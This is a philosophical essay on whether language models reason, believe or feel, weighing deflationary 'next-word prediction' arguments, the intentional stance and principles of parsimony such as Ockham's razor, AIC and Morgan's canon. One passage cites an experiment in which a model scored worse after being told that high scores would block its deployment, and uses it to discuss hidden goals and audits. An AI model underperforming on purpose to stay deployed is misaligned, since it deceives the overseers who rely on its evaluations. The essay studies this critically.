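| Training | The model learned to predict text full of people's reports of their experiences, so its own reports give us no reason to think it has any | Coherent text is a sign of understanding only in something that learned language by communicating with others, and the model didn't |
| Mechanism | The model's apparent assertions are successful next-word predictions, so we don't need beliefs to explain them | The model multiplies matrices, which involves no body, and pain requires a body, so it can't be in pain when it avoids "pain" in a game |

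Exclusion arguments rule out a mental state, so they always compete with explanations that rely on that state. For example, if pain requires a body and a model has no body, the model is not in pain. This argument depends on its first premise, and cognitive scientists still disagree about whether experience requires a body. Seth's claim that computation alone isn't enough for consciousness works the same way. The argument that models lack understanding has a further problem, because post-training rewards replies that people like, and a model might well learn something about what people want and mean in the process.

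*Deflating Deflationism* calls the prospects for exclusion arguments "bleak". That seems too pessimistic when the person making the argument has independent reasons to accept a particular theory of pain or consciousness. But that person still has to defend the theory, and pointing out that the model multiplies matrices doesn't defend it.

### Predicting and reasoning

"Predicting the next word" describes a model's task but not how the model does it. Similarly, a pupil writing digits in boxes in an arithmetic exam may be adding, remembering the answers or copying from a neighbour. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of a text that says all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then stops at "therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word here is also a small exercise in logic. Training texts contain many such exercises, so a model could get better at prediction by learning to reason,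 though this doesn't show that any model has done so.

Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, imagines breeding chimpanzees for a trillion years for their ability to guess the next word in internet texts. The early winners often pick "the". Later ones complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and later still some can work out from "Jeff Bezos is Amazon's CEO" how to complete "Amazon's CEO is". The breeders select for the same ability throughout, but what goes on in the chimpanzees' heads changes enormously.

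Grunewald describes something similar in a very small model that researchers trained on modular addition, where the total wraps round to zero like the hours on a clock. The model soon got the training examples right but failed on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly succeeded on the new ones too. The researchers found that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle. Its objective had not changed, but it had gone from memorising answers to using a general method.

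Memorisation competes with reasoning as an explanation, because a model that solves a problem by recalling the answer is not working it out, though it could do some of each on different problems. Association also competes with reasoning, but it may not compete with thinking. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so in a purely associative way.

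Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) because developers pre-trained it to do that. They argue that this reasoning is mistaken because it leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the term "Justaism" for dismissing models as "just" something simple without specifying which capacity they lack.

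A quick check is to delete "only" or "just" and see whether the two explanations still conflict. "Claude is predicting the next word" and "Claude is reasoning" can both be true. "Claude is only predicting the next word" conflicts with "Claude is reasoning" because "only" asserts that there is no reasoning, which is what the argument was meant to show.

We already accept explanations of people's behaviour at several levels. A neuroscientist can describe the firing of neurons that moved a woman's hand, and her friend can say that she wanted the salt. Deflationists can respond that the neurons are enough and the wanting causes nothing. Some philosophers take this seriously, because otherwise the movement seems to have two sufficient causes. But this is an argument against mental causes in general, so it applies to people as much as to Claude. A deflationist who accepts mental causes in people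 has to explain why one level of explanation rules out the other only in machines.

A lower-level description can also fail to answer the question. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so next-word prediction can't explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also ask why anyone who wants the lowest-level description would stop at words, when the model could equally be described as "just" crunching numbers.

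Their other argument is that post-training changes what models are for. It optimises them for answering questions and giving advice, so they are no longer just next-word predictors, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as one. This is a reasonable point about function, but a model whose function is to give advice could still produce it by shallow pattern matching.

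### Where the explanations do compete

Suppose a model writes that it feels lonely. As Seth argued about talk of consciousness, we would expect a model trained on human writing to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that this is plausibly a complete explanation of the report, and one that competes with the explanation that the model is lonely.

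Training on human text undercuts the loneliness explanation but not the reasoning one, because reasoning could be part of how the training produced the output. To continue new logical arguments correctly, a model needs some way of getting from premises to conclusions, and reasoning would be one. To continue a lonely person's diary, it needs to predict what lonely people write, and being lonely would not obviously help. The experience of loneliness therefore looks like an addition to an account that was already complete.

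The two explanations compete only over the report. If a model would write the same sentence whether or not it was lonely, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so someone with other grounds for thinking the model was lonely could keep them. The argument is also weaker for reports that human writing would not lead us to expect, since the training text explains them less easily.

### Does next-word prediction predict anything?

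Even if two explanations compete, the simpler one is better only if they are otherwise about equally good. *Deflating Deflationism* objects that "it predicts the next word" is uninformative, because it fits whatever the model writes. Claude is predicting the next word whether it solves a puzzle or gets it wrong. In principle we could explain all human behaviour as matter in motion, but that wouldn't tell us what anyone will do tomorrow. By contrast, the claim that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs implies that the model should succeed at a range of tasks, so failing them would be evidence against the claim.

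Some replies don't answer this objection. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that the "reasoning" in a model such as GPT-5 is still implemented through token completion. That's true, but it gives us no reason to expect the model to give one answer rather than another. Deflationists can also say that a next-word predictor should be fragile, passing familiar tests but failing slightly altered ones. *Deflating Deflationism* answers that this expectation comes from the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching. Training on next words is compatible with both that hypothesis and a general ability.

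A much better reply is available from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, who derived specific predictions from the training objective and tested them. One of their tasks was to decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The model needs the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

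Only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor on the right should be enough to identify it, however common or rare the message is. But a model won't have learned that factor perfectly, so several candidates will remain, and P(output) will push the model towards the one that looks most like ordinary writing. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do worse when the correct answer was an improbable string of words.

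Their prediction was correct. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. It also did worse with ciphers that are rare on the internet. When a message encoded with a shift of 12 should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

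Since GPT-4, developers have added a great deal of training aimed at reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way. It did better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. They concluded that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. When a model gets a task right every time, accuracy can't show the effect, but the amount of text the model writes before answering sometimes can. On acronyms, o1 scored about 100% on both a common and a rare version of the task, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

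The training objective therefore does predict something, and calling it an empty explanation is too strong as a general rule. That criticism still applies to anyone who invokes next-word prediction only after seeing the output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that people should distinguish training on next tokens from generating text one token at a time, because they can cause different failures.

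All of this is compatible with models reasoning. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, and say explicitly that they aren't claiming models can't do them. People's reasoning is also affected by things that should be irrelevant. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report the same weakness in language models. A model that leans towards probable answers could be reasoning imperfectly, so this evidence meets the demand for predictions but not Competition.

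### Failing an altered test

Deflationists have another argument that doesn't depend on a model's history. They change a task slightly, find that the model fails, and infer that it never had the capacity its earlier success suggested. This argument does satisfy Competition, since a model that had only memorised the familiar version should fail the changed task, while a model with a general ability should succeed.

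The best-known example is the false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child or model being tested has to say where Sally will look. Language models pass the standard version, which appears throughout their training data. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on stories that other researchers generated to be difficult. Results like these are good evidence that the earlier scores overstated what those models could do. It is less clear whether the models could track beliefs at all.

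The usual answer relies on the distinction between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily consider the first possibility for language models but rarely the second.

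They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a competence:

- The test may require an unrelated skill. Models often seem to know more grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask which sentence is better.
- The model may not have enough computation available. It may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.
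- Another process may interfere. In models trained on modular addition, memorised answers can go on causing errors after the general method has formed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a small model that failed 29 maths problems when it gave its single most probable answer, but solved them after reinforcement learning. When researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved every problem at least once. It could therefore already produce the solutions before the training, though one success in 64 attempts is a generous standard.

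Someone who claims that a model has a competence can excuse any failure by saying that something got in the way. To avoid this, they have to name the obstacle, remove it and see whether performance recovers. For example, models' scores dropped on letter puzzles when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some took the drop as evidence that models lack a general grasp of analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If a model still fails with the interpreter, the model's defenders should give up that excuse.

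Success needs the same scrutiny. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 192 versions of the false-belief test, including some in which the character sees the object move and so has a true belief. When the question was where the character "thinks" the object is, rather than where the character "goes" to get it, models did better if the character's belief was false and worse if it was true. The models seem to have learned that writers often use "thinks" for people who are mistaken. If the study had tested only false beliefs, this bias would have looked like skill. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't infer that the models lack genuine reasoning about minds, because the bias could interfere with such reasoning, and the same wording affects people in similar ways.

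Sahin and colleagues looked inside two models and found components that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Much the same components respond to an out-of-date photograph, and to a copied variable in a computer program after the original has changed. Memorised stories about Sally can't easily explain this. Whether it counts as theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, depends on what the term requires. If it requires machinery dedicated to minds, which many neuroscientists think people have, then a general mechanism for spotting mismatches is a competing explanation. If it only requires getting other people's beliefs right, the mechanism may be how the model does that. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence.

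### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method for predicting what a system will do without first settling what is inside it. In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), we take this stance when we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will do what would be rational given those states. If this works, the thing is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, based on what a thing is made of, and the design stance, based on what it is for. Descriptions from the three stances don't compete, so we can describe the same bedtime message as voltages on a chip, as the output of a product built to be helpful, and as an attempt to get the user to rest.

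It is less clear how much the stance commits anyone to. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett treated the matter as pragmatic and left open whether the object "really" has beliefs. He later held that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts well is a believer in the full sense. Chalmers uses the same method to attribute quasi-beliefs, without claiming that predictive success makes something a believer in the full sense.

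*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what language models do, and that researchers already use its vocabulary. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) agrees that the stance often helps but finds it harder to apply to models than to people or animals. The reasons include the instability Congdon complained about and models' readiness to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

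The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, worries more about the people using the stance. She thinks we are bad at noticing when we have slipped from reasoning "as if" to projecting. A model may write as though it fully understands a suicidal user's situation, and taking that understanding for granted could harm the user. This is a good reason to be careful with the stance, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

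Hullman also reports a proposal by the philosopher Keith Frankish. He thinks a chatbot would be useless if we couldn't take the intentional stance towards it, but that we need to attribute only one desire to it, the desire to play the game of human-like chat, which its makers trained it to have. On this view, it is a mistake to give a retired model its own blog because it asked for one, since making such requests is part of the game.

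"Claude wants the user to rest" and "Claude wants to say what this conversation calls for" are explanations at the same level, unlike the brake pads and the red light, and they compete to explain why Claude sent the message. The second, Frankish's, is simpler because it replaces many desires with one. But it could easily become as empty as the worst uses of "next-word prediction", because whatever a model writes, someone can say afterwards that the conversation called for it. Frankish also points out that people back up their words with other behaviour, which suggests a way to avoid this. If Claude could also control the user's calendar, a desire for the user to rest should affect how it handles late meetings as well as what it says.

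## Applying parsimony: which kind of simplicity counts as evidence

Frankish explains Claude's messages with one desire where most people would use many. It is natural to count that in his favour by appealing to Ockham's razor, or the principle of parsimony. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity".

Simple theories are easy to understand and often beautiful, but that doesn't make them true. According to the entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Isaac Newton argued in an unpublished manuscript that his principles of parsimony were justified because God created the laws of nature. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on God needs another reason to think that the simpler of two explanations is better.

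"Simple" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which depends on the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which depends on how many kinds of things the theory postulates. "A ghost did it" is a short explanation, but it is less parsimonious than one that doesn't postulate ghosts and is otherwise the same.

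The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Ockham's razor is a family of principles, each of which works only under certain conditions. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), he describes three ways simplicity could bear on what we should believe. The simpler hypothesis might make the evidence more probable, predict new data more accurately, or have been more probable before any evidence came in.

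### One cause or two

Sober's account of evidence starts from the law of likelihood:

Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ exactly when P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂).

The likelihood ratio we used for the charge of projection rests on this same comparison, which applies to any kind of evidence. Simplicity isn't part of the law, and it matters here only when the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. This often happens when one hypothesis involves a single cause and the other involves two.

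Suppose two chatbots from the same company both end their replies in Latin, and that one chatbot in a hundred picks up such a habit by itself. If they acquired it separately, the probability that both would have it is 1 in 10,000. If instead they shared their training data, and one batch of data in a hundred gives the habit to every model trained on it, the probability is 1 in 100. The evidence therefore favours the shared cause by a factor of 100.

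That result depends on what we assumed about the company. If its engineers check each new model for the odd habits of the last one and remove them, a shared origin makes it less likely that both chatbots will speak Latin. The same observation would then favour separate causes. Sober makes the general point that whether an observation favours a common cause or separate causes depends on our assumptions, and that we need evidence about the world to know which assumptions hold.

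Evidence for a common cause also doesn't show what the cause is. At around 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories without being asked, and at about the same age they want to know the names of everything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this correlation as evidence that the two changes have a common cause. The popular theory that the cause is a new way of representing the world needs its own support. Similarly, if the models that most often tell users to go to bed also most often remind them to drink water, the two habits probably have a common cause. That cause could be a caring character, or it could be a large batch of wellness articles in the training data.

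### Predicting the next thousand conversations

Someone with enough adjustable numbers can make a theory fit any set of data perfectly. The trouble is that such a theory also fits the accidents in the data, which won't recur, so it often predicts new data badly. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to balance fit against complexity, now called the Akaike Information Criterion:

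AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, the quantities in a model that are estimated from the data. L is the probability the model assigns to the data when those parameters are set to the values that make this probability highest. A better fit lowers the score, each extra parameter raises it by 2, and the model with the lowest score is best. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* uses the equivalent form ln L − k, where higher is better. Akaike proved, from fairly general assumptions, that this form gives an unbiased estimate of how accurately a model will predict new data from the same source.

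An invented example shows how the formula works. Somebody collects 500 short conversations with Claude and 500 long ones, and finds that Claude suggested sleep in 10 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones. The simplest model assumes one rate for all conversations. The rate that fits best is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, which gives

ln L = 50 ln 0.05 + 950 ln 0.95 = −198.5

A second model allows short and long conversations to have different rates. The best values are 2% and 8%, which give

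ln L = 10 ln 0.02 + 490 ln 0.98 + 40 ln 0.08 + 460 ln 0.92 = −188.4

A third model has the same two rates and a parameter called "tic", which improves no prediction.

| Model (invented data) | k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all conversations | 1 | 397.0 | 399.0 |
| Separate rates for short and long | 2 | 376.8 | 380.8 |
| Separate rates plus "tic" | 3 | 376.8 | 382.8 |

The model with separate rates scores 18.2 points better than the simpler model, because the improvement in fit far outweighs the penalty for one extra parameter. The length of a conversation therefore helps to predict whether Claude will suggest sleep. Including "tic" adds a 2-point penalty without improving the fit, so someone who only wants to predict the next thousand conversations should leave it out.

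None of this shows that Claude has no tic. AIC estimates how well a model will predict, and Sober stresses that a model we know to be false can be expected to predict better than one we know to be true. Which model scores better also depends on the amount of data. If the invented study had found 1 suggestion in 50 short conversations and 4 in 50 long ones, the rates would be the same as before, but the one-rate and two-rate models would both score 41.7. With less data in the same proportions, the one-rate model would score better because we would have too few conversations to estimate two rates well, even though Claude would be no different.

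The effect of the "tic" parameter also can't be estimated separately from the effect of length. Suppose its advocate says that the extra 6 percentage points in long conversations come partly from their length and partly from the tic. The data determine only the total, so a split of 6 and 0 fits exactly as well as 3 and 3. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, and Sober points out that AIC doesn't apply to it, since there is no unique set of best-fitting values. The score of 382.8 is what the model would get if we ignored this and added AIC's penalty for the parameter. To make "tic" a proper competitor, its advocate would have to describe a situation in which the tic and the length of the conversation have different effects.

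The winning model also doesn't show whether Claude behaves differently late in a conversation. Suppose each long conversation contains four times as many replies as a short one, and every reply has the same independent chance of mentioning sleep. If 2% of short conversations contain a sleep message, then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of long ones should too. This model has only one parameter, fits the data almost as well as the two separate rates, and scores 378.8. The worst model in the table also has one parameter but scores 20 points worse. The model with separate rates scores only 2 points worse, which is the penalty for its extra parameter and a weak reason to prefer the one-parameter model.

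A hidden cause can also make a model simpler. On the generous reading of "character tic", Claude's trained character produces the messages, so changing the system prompt should make little difference. If Claude were tested with four system prompts, a model with a separate message rate for each prompt would have four parameters, while a model based on the trained character would need one. If the four rates came out about equal, the trained-character model would score up to 6 points better. Sober gives a similar example with two sets of pressure and temperature measurements from a kettle. One line through both sets needs three parameters and two separate lines need six, so the single line can score better even though it fits slightly worse.

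The best model also depends on what we want to predict. In a study by Jensen and colleagues that Sober discusses, six chimpanzees chose whether to give another chimp food without losing anything themselves. The pooled results suggested that chimps don't care whether others benefit, but two of the six showed possible signs of altruism. Sober argues that predicting the group and predicting each chimp are different tasks, and the best model for one may not be the best for the other. Similarly, a single rate for Claude across all conversations might predict next month's total well but predict poorly how Claude responds to a nurse who always writes to it after a night shift.

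### Silence and denial

Some people have thought that simpler hypotheses are more probable from the start. In 1921 the Bayesian statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line is also a limiting case of a parabola, so "the points lie on a straight line" can't be more probable than "the points lie on a parabola or a straight line". Sober doesn't think much of the general idea either, but he accepts it in one special case, where one hypothesis is part of the other:

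P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

This holds because A can be true with B or without it:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

Since no probability is negative, the total can't be smaller than either part. The same reasoning applies after any amount of evidence.

Someone who asserts A and B takes at least as much risk of being wrong as someone who asserts only A. If there is evidence for A but none for B, adding B risks error without justification. This is the reasoning behind the razor of silence, the rule that we should not assert an extra claim without evidence for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds this reasoning in John Stuart Mill, who saw no point in explaining an event by A and B when A is enough.

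The razor of denial is stronger. It requires us to assert that an extra claim is false if we have no evidence for it. That means preferring "A and not B" to "A and B". The inequality doesn't justify this preference, because it only implies that neither can be more probable than A alone. If P(A) is 0.9, "A and B" might have a probability of 0.1 and "A and not B" 0.8, or the other way round.

Sober makes the point with apples. A basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But we would have to know something about baskets to say whether it is more likely to contain exactly two or exactly one. Velasco, in a review of Sober's book on Ockham's razor, compares silence to agnosticism and denial to atheism.

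People often use the razor of denial when they argue about hidden goals in AI systems. In the maths experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model did worse after researchers told it that scoring above half would stop its deployment. Suppose the drop would be equally probable whether or not the model had a hidden goal of being deployed, so that it is no evidence for one. By the razor of silence, a researcher should report that the warning lowered the score and not attribute the goal. A critic who says that the model has no such goal is using the razor of denial. That is also a claim about the inside of the model that the drop doesn't support, so by the razor of silence the critic shouldn't make it either.

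Denial needs evidence of its own. Imagine an audit that detects a hidden goal 80% of the time when there is one and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there isn't. If we start at 20% and the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls to about 5%:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

If nobody carries out the audit, we also have no evidence of a hidden goal, but the probability is still 20%.

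Even behaviourism, the school of psychology best known for avoiding talk of minds, had a version that took no position on whether inner states exist, called methodological behaviourism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents as a defence of this version B. F. Skinner's argument that claims about inner states could "throw light on the relationship" between a stimulus and a response but could not change it. Critics who say that a language model has no goals go further, because they deny that an inner state exists.

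We can't use the inequality to choose between "Claude wants the user to rest" and "Claude wants to say what this conversation calls for". Neither is the other with something added, so the explanation with fewer desires isn't necessarily more probable.

### Morgan's canon

Morgan's canon, a famous rule about animal minds, looks like Ockham's razor but has a different basis. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we may not treat an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could account for it. Morgan's dog opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to repeat what had worked, though an observer might have thought it understood latches.

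Most psychologists now read Morgan's canon as a principle of parsimony. Morgan didn't, and warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Sober (2000) explains in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us, and meant the canon to counteract its appeal. He also meant that if a lower faculty is enough to explain a behaviour, we should conclude that the higher one is absent. In 1903 he added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

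Scholars disagree about Morgan's motives. A common reading is that he wanted to protect psychologists from anthropomorphism. The psychologist Roger Thomas objects that this doesn't fit well with Morgan's method of examining one's own mind and reasoning by analogy to the animal's. Lancaster University's *Canon of parsimony* likewise describes the canon as guidance on using introspection to understand animals rather than a denial that they have minds. The historian Gregory Radick traces the canon to the philologist Max Müller's claim that reason requires language. In Radick's account, Morgan replaced that claim with an evolutionary argument after research on animal communication had cast doubt on it.

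If every animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one, Morgan's canon has to compare "only the lower faculty" with "both", and that comparison depends on facts about animals. The canon therefore can't be derived from P(A) ≥ P(A and B), which implies only that an animal is at least as likely to have the lower faculty as to have both. Sober points out that no evidence could ever reverse this inequality, whereas Morgan thought that evidence could show an animal to have the higher faculty. The canon also makes us less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks but more likely to overlook one it has, so it isn't enough to say that it prevents mistakes.

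Morgan thought that evolution supplied the missing facts. Philosophers have generally considered his argument fatally flawed, and Sober used to agree. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) now say it is a good argument given Morgan's assumptions, which they don't set out to defend. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, if the lower faculty already produces all the useful behaviour, we should expect the higher one not to have evolved, so it is reasonable to deny that the animal has it.

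Both of Morgan's assumptions are doubtful for language models. Training tends to preserve what earns rewards or improves predictions, which resembles his second assumption. But OpenAI rewarded its model's playful style only under the Nerdy prompt, and the goblins spread to conversations without that prompt. A trait can therefore appear where it brings no advantage if it was useful elsewhere in training. We would have to know about all of training, not just the conversation in front of us, to conclude that a capacity would have been useless. The first assumption is also doubtful, because language models don't acquire skills in a familiar order. Some could solve letter-string analogies while still being bad at counting.

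Sober proposes a better rule, which doesn't depend on whether a faculty is higher or lower. If two models fit the data equally well and one has all the other's parameters plus some extra ones, we should prefer the one without the extras. But if a model with a higher faculty fits the data equally well with fewer parameters overall, parsimony favours that model. Psychologists have argued for years about whether adding a higher faculty simplifies models of chimpanzee behaviour in this way.

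### Shared ancestors and shared text

The primatologist Frans de Waal used parsimony to reach the opposite conclusion from the one people usually draw from Morgan. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee at a research centre who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming. She then mingled with the other chimps, keeping her lips closed for minutes if necessary, and sprayed the visitors when they came near. If a child did this, nobody would hesitate to say she had planned it. De Waal uses "anthropodenial" to mean refusing to credit animals with traits they share with us, the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism.

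His argument from parsimony relies on ancestry. Biologists who reconstruct family trees often prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. All living birds have wings, for example, and it is simpler to suppose that they inherited them from a winged ancestor than that wings evolved many times. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. If chimpanzees do so for the same reason, empathy could have evolved once, in an ancestor of both species. If they do so for some other reason, there must have been at least two changes.

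Sober asks when fewer changes amount to better evidence. He shows that they do if a trait is more probable in a descendant whose ancestor had it, if nothing about the process is certain, and if the two lines evolve independently after they split. It then follows that

P(humans have M | chimps have M) > P(humans have M | chimps have A)

where M is the mental state and A is another mechanism that would produce the same behaviour. By the law of likelihood, our own empathy is evidence of empathy in chimps. How strong the evidence is depends on the two probabilities. If they were 0.6 and 0.3, say, and we began with a 10% probability that chimps comfort their young out of empathy, we would end up at about 18%. De Waal concluded that the anthropomorphic hypothesis was the more probable one, but the argument shows only that it is more probable than it was before we considered the human case.

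The argument also has limits. Some ants raid other colonies and put the captives to work, which biologists have called "slave-making", but ants and humans didn't inherit this behaviour from a common ancestor. Parsimony therefore gives us no reason to think it has the same psychological causes in both. And if we discover that two species produce the same behaviour with different neural mechanisms, the count of changes no longer favours either hypothesis.

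Language models share no ancestors with us. Sober discussed computers briefly in 2000 and thought that extrapolating from our own case to theirs was arguably unjustified. People build computers to produce certain behaviour, which doesn't by itself suggest that the mechanisms behind it resemble ours. He left open the possibility of attributing mental states to computers, but we would have to do so from their behaviour, without help from what we know about ourselves.

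But part of de Waal's argument might survive because, as Sober notes in the same paper, shared ancestry is only one kind of common cause. Children speak Korean because their parents do, with no gene for Korean involved, and two students of the same teacher may resemble each other because they both learned from her. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human writers, so the question is which of their traits this kind of learning passes on.

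A student who imitates a homesick teacher may acquire her accent without becoming homesick. But if she teaches him long division, he needs some way of dividing to get new problems right. For the same reason, the fact that people reason is better evidence that a model reasons than the fact that people feel lonely is that a model feels lonely. Even then, it is evidence that the model can reason, not that it reasons the way people do. The small model that added by rotation, for example, could add but used a different method from people.

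De Waal's argument works much better when comparing one language model with another. A company often trains successive models on overlapping data, and OpenAI thinks that goblin-heavy outputs from its earlier models went into the training of later ones, which is close to inheritance. PCWorld lists several Claude models that told people to go to bed. A single origin in their shared training is more parsimonious than a separate origin in each model, and it probably also makes the pattern more likely. But the cause may instead be something shared in the models' surroundings, such as similar instructions from Anthropic. Sober illustrates this with flu, which you and your neighbour can both have without inheriting it.

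### Doubts about simple models

The link between simplicity and prediction is weaker than scientists used to think. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of parsimony that people often confuse. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, and parsimonious by constraints if few patterns of data would fit it. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many components but is parsimonious by constraints because its predictions are extremely precise. A model with a single parameter, however, can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant if its equation is unusual enough.

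Frankish's explanation has only one component, but it puts very few constraints on Claude's replies unless someone specifies in advance what a conversation calls for. The law of likelihood favours more constrained hypotheses when their predictions are correct. A hypothesis that treats 100 possible replies as equally likely gives each a probability of 1%, while one that allows only four, all equally likely, gives each 25%. If Claude writes one of the four, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 25, however many desires that hypothesis involves.

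Counting parameters can also mislead. Dubova and colleagues describe a curve-fitting experiment with data from a cubic equation, which has terms up to x³. A straight line was too simple to predict new points well, and an equation with terms up to x²⁰ was too erratic. The cubic did well, but so did an equation with terms up to x¹⁰⁰⁰. This is called double descent, because the error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. One likely reason is that the usual fitting methods favour smooth solutions, which adds constraints that the equation lacks. It is still unclear how well such models do in entirely new settings. But a large number of parameters is not enough to show that a language model has memorised its training data.

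The invented sleep study avoids this problem because its models use only two or three parameters for 1,000 conversations. It is more likely to have another problem that Dubova and colleagues discuss, leaving out something important. In data on LEGO sets, the relationship between the price and the minimum age on the box can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. In the sleep study, users might be more likely to mention feeling tired in long conversations. If so, the model with separate rates would predict well as long as people kept using Claude in the same way, but it would wrongly predict what would happen if someone cut the conversations short.

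Starting assumptions can go wrong in the same way. If most untested drugs of a certain kind have no effect, it makes sense to assume that a new one has none until a trial shows otherwise. It makes less sense to assume that aspirin has no side effects, given how much we know about what it does in the body. Similarly, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a language model has no hidden goal if few models trained in a similar way have one, but the simplicity of that assumption is not a further reason to believe it.

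Dubova and colleagues still want scientists to use simple models, but suggest that it can help to start with a complex model, find out what structure it has picked up, and then compress it. Psychologists did this with about 40 million human decisions about moral dilemmas, using a complex machine-learning model to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Starting with a simple model can also send research in the wrong direction. In a computer simulation of a scientific community, scientists who chose experiments at random learned more than those who used their oversimplified models to choose them.

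In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris argues that simplicity may be more useful for thinking of hypotheses than for choosing between them. He lists nine definitions of a simple mental process used in animal psychology. A process might be simple because it is common among species, uses little energy or requires little learning, and these definitions often disagree. When researchers reported two puffins that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, one critic proposed that the birds had been playing with the sticks and scratched themselves by accident. This explanation is simpler in the sense that many birds scratch and play, while few use tools. Others replied that puffins already choose and handle materials when they build nests, so using a stick as a tool would require little that is new.

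The critic's suggestion was still useful, because it gave people something else to look for. The same happened with scrub jays and other birds that hide food and come back for it. Many researchers thought that these birds remember particular past events. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built a model of a simpler possibility, in which the birds learn only which hiding places tend to be rewarding. Both explanations fit the results of 28 experiments. In a survey of 220 psychologists who study animals, about half said that Morgan's canon, or the related distinction between association and cognition, helped them design control experiments.

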